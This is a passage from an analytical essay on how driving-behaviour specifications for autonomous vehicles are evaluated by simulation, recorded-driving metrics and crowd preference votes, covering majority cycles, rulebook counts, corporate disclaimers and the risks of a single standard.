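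Crowd labels avoid part of the circularity. The experts who wrote the 2021 rulebook had not seen the votes, so agreement between the rulebook and the votes is real evidence. But Helou and colleagues selected scenarios to highlight trade-offs between driving rules, so a conflict nobody had thought of could enter the dataset only by chance. The labels also reflect the priorities of 65 particular people. If a developer adjusts a specification to fit the votes and then reports its agreement with the same votes, the argument is circular again.

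Crash outcomes are good evidence about harm, and they seem less dependent on anyone's priorities than other measures. But a fleet that never left its depot would have no crashes, so a comparison also needs a value for completed journeys, and someone has to decide how to weigh delays against injuries. The comparison also needs a definition of severity. Chang and colleagues score a collision with a pedestrian by adding the kinetic energy the car loses to the energy the pedestrian gains, and a simple count of injuries could rank the same crashes differently.

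Researchers can sometimes compare specifications without agreeing on a score. If one specification leads to fewer collisions, more clearance and quicker journeys than another, and does no worse on anything else, it ranks higher under every sensible weighting. The choice of score matters only when each specification is better at something. Researchers can find out how often that happens by scoring the same runs in several ways and reporting which rankings stay the same.

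### The strategies observe different things

The three strategies also collect different information, so no single one can answer every question about a specification:

| What matters | Closed-loop simulation | Metrics on recordings | Annotated preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| rare collisions | yes, if someone stages them | almost none in the data | yes, if the video shows the contact clearly |
| interaction | only as realistic as the simulated drivers | real, but only in response to what the human did | none in the Reasonable Crowd, where traffic never reacts |
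| clearance | the distance | the distance, and what drivers usually leave | whether the gap looks large enough |
| yielding | whether the car gave way | whether the human gave way | whether people think the car should have |
| comfort | acceleration and jerk | acceleration and jerk | very little |
| legality | laws that someone has turned into code | the same, if the map and signals are correct | opinions about what is reasonable |
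| public acceptance | none | a hint, from how people drive | direct, but only for the people asked |

Measurement alone may not be enough to test a rule. One of the 14 rules in the Reasonable Crowd requires the car to slow down for a pedestrian in its path, even when it would keep a safe distance anyway, because the pedestrian should feel safe. A simulator can measure the braking, but only people can report whether it reassures them. Helou and colleagues therefore recommend their dataset for questions of etiquette, such as how much room to leave. It is much less useful for questions of law, because their rule on staying in lane counts every crossing of a lane boundary as a violation, including legal ones.

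A strategy may also be able to observe something but rarely do so. Hajieghrary and colleagues' planner had no term for stop signs, yet it complied with the stop-sign rule 98.8% of the time, compared with 99.1% for the human replay. Their formula counts every moment without a relevant stop sign as compliant, and stop signs were rarely relevant. The figure is therefore weak evidence of whether the planner can handle a stop sign.

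These differences are a good reason to use several methods, and approval authorities already require a combination of methods for whole vehicles. But the differences don't explain why the field has no agreed combination for behaviour specifications. The harder problem is choosing between specifications when the methods disagree, for example if one does better in simulation and the crowd prefers another.

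### Majorities can form a cycle

Combining annotators' judgements can fail even when each annotator is consistent. Suppose three annotators compare three runs. The car waits behind the truck in the first, passes it slowly in the second and passes it briskly in the third.

| Annotator | Best | Second | Worst | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | waits | passes slowly | passes briskly | someone may step out from behind the truck |
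| B | passes slowly | passes briskly | waits | the car should get on with its journey, preferably gently |
| C | passes briskly | waits | passes slowly | a car should pass decisively or not at all |

Two of the three annotators prefer waiting to the slow pass (A and C), the slow pass to the brisk one (A and B), and the brisk pass to waiting (B and C). These majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever run a specification ranks first, two annotators would rather have a different one.

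A single score per run cannot represent this cycle. Each run wins three of its six votes, so the Bradley-Terry model, which produced the Reasonable Crowd's labels, gives all three runs the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the annotators had no preference. A few more votes would probably break the tie, but if the cycle remained, the resulting order would contradict at least one majority. Any specification that ranks the runs from best to worst must also contradict at least one majority, so some disagreement with the crowd may be unavoidable.

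Helou and colleagues report no cycles, but they could not have found any in their labels, because labels based on one score per run always form a consistent order. Someone could look for cycles in the published votes.

Cycles may matter little in this dataset. If the same consistent people vote on all three pairs, each person can agree with at most two of the three majorities in a cycle, so at least one majority must be two thirds or smaller. At most 326 of the 1,682 pairs were that close. This limit is approximate because different annotators voted on different pairs, but cycles are a poor explanation for the errors that specifications made where nine in ten people agreed.

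Cycles could matter more when an organisation combines test methods. If simulation, recordings and a crowd each rank three specifications in a different order, the majority rankings can form the same cycle as the three annotators' rankings of the three runs. Two of the methods would place A above B, two would place B above C, and two would place C above A. The organisation could average the results instead, but it would have to choose a weight for each method, and those weights would again reflect somebody's priorities.

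### The number of possible rulebooks

The sheer number of specifications might also explain the lack of a standard. With n rules, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of rules to rank. Helou and colleagues count three possibilities for each pair, so 14 rules have 91 pairs and up to

3⁹¹ ≈ 2.6 × 10⁴³

possible rulebooks. This is a rough count. It includes contradictory sets of priorities, such as A above B, B above C and C above A, and it doesn't distinguish rules of equal rank from rules with no ranking between them. The figure of more than 10³⁵ that Chang and colleagues give for 19 rules leaves out the contradictions. The 2021 formula would give about 4 × 10⁸¹ for the same 19 rules, so the two figures are not comparable.

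Searching for the right rulebook is hard mainly because many of the 1,682 labels in the Reasonable Crowd concern the same few conflicts, and some are close to an even split. The large number of possible rulebooks matters less. A well-chosen question to the crowd could rule out half of the remaining rulebooks, so 145 clear answers could in principle identify a single one, since 2¹⁴⁵ is larger than 3⁹¹. A team that only wants to compare two finished specifications doesn't need to search at all.

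Grouping rules leaves far fewer orders to search. Chang and colleagues rank seven groups instead of 19 separate rules, which gives 7! = 5,040 possible orders if no groups tie. Their experiment on the Reasonable Crowd had only 24 possible orders. A simple method that repeatedly made the most helpful swap took two rounds to reach the same agreement with the crowd as trying all 24.

This saving depends on two assumptions. Rules of a similar kind must deserve similar priority, and every rule in a higher group must outrank every rule in a lower one. Suppose one group contains the rules on keeping to the correct side of the road and staying off the pavement. Moving progress above that group lets an ambulance drive against the traffic, but also along the pavement. To allow only the first, the designer has to split the group, which increases the number of possible orders again.

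Neither team offers its rulebook as the standard. Helou and colleagues say they included theirs to explore how to assess and improve a rulebook, and Chang and colleagues describe their group orders as reference baselines that users can change.

### What companies publish

Researchers can compare only the specifications they can see, and these may differ from the ones used in vehicles on the road. Hajieghrary and colleagues state in a notice that their paper describes no production system and does not reflect the proprietary safety architecture of any Torc or Daimler Truck product. Shinde and colleagues, also at Torc, include a notice that nothing in their paper establishes a minimum or maximum standard of care, or fully specifies any validation process that Torc actually uses.

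A standard of care is the level of caution the law expects, and a company that falls below it can be liable. The notice's wording suggests Torc was concerned that a court might hold it to a list its own engineers had published. This is an inference, since the notice doesn't give this reason. If it is right, a company that publishes a detailed specification takes a legal risk and lets competitors use the work for free. Secrecy isn't complete, however, since Helou and colleagues, most of them at Motional, released their rules, videos and votes.

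Companies also operate in very different places, which calls for different rules and scenarios but doesn't require a different method of testing. Shinde and colleagues list 21 behaviours: eight for motorways, eight for towns and five for hubs, the depots where trucks queue and dock. In a hub, a truck has to follow the site's own rules as well as traffic law, and the number of trucks that each loading bay can handle becomes an important objective. A specification for a hub would therefore have little in common with one for a robotaxi. But researchers could still show depot workers videos of docking trucks and collect their votes, in the same way as for city streets.

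Academic incentives may matter more. A team with a new planner can add a row to an existing benchmark table and claim an improvement. No such table exists for specifications, so a team proposing one has to find a planner, scenarios and an independent standard before it can report any result. Other teams are unlikely to repeat the same test.

### Five gaps in published work

Shinde and colleagues identify five gaps in the published literature on specifying and validating driving behaviour:

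- Nobody has formally specified how a vehicle should change from one behaviour to another, for example when it leaves a motorway and enters a town.
- There is no public measure of how much of a behaviour specification a set of scenarios covers.
- There are no public benchmarks for driving in hubs.
- No public system checks compliance at the scale of a deployed fleet in simulations where other road users react.
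- No public framework adjusts the balance between safety, compliance, comfort and efficiency to suit the operating domain.

They caution that the list covers only published work, and that companies may deal with some of these problems through unpublished methods. The list therefore shows only that outsiders have no solutions they can examine or adopt, not that the industry has none.

The gap in measuring coverage affects comparison most directly, because two specifications can look equally good if the scenarios never bring out their differences. Chang and colleagues offer a possible starting point by counting how many different combinations of rules each driving agent broke. In the common scenarios with pedestrians, the rule-based planner broke 291 combinations and the learned agent 350. But this count depends on the agent as well as the scenarios, so a better driver would make the same scenarios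 appear to cover less. A measure for comparing specifications would need to count the conflicts between rules that the scenarios create, however well an agent handles them.

The same researchers have also begun to adjust priorities to the situation. They suggest ranking predictable driving higher in dense traffic, and clearance higher when a car's brakes are weak. The examples are sensible, but the paper doesn't test whether people agree with them.

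### The case against a single standard

The lack of a standard may be partly a good thing, because a standard that required only one strategy would discard useful evidence. Each strategy can detect faults that the others miss, and a specification that does well in several imperfect tests has better support than one with a high score in a single test.

A standard method could also encourage developers to exploit its flaws. Hajieghrary and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target, and one of their experiments shows how this could happen. Every tenth of a second, they moved the simulated car part of the way towards the human driver's recorded position. Moving it a quarter of the way each time was enough to keep it almost exactly on the recorded path. The penalty for not matching the recording practically disappeared, while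 compliance with the safety and regulatory rules stayed close to the human's throughout. The movement was artificial because it ignored how a real car steers. But if an overall score that included those two rules became the standard, developers could improve their results by copying the recording without making the car any safer.

Using several methods makes such shortcuts easier to detect. For example, a planner that gained points on the old CARLA leaderboard by stopping partway along its route would probably do badly if passengers rated it. However, a developer who can choose between methods can report only the one that gives the best result.

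Even if the argument against a single score is right, researchers could still agree to share a set of runs and votes while leaving the method of scoring open. Developers would soon tune their specifications to the public pairs, so the organisers would have to keep some pairs secret and replace them regularly.
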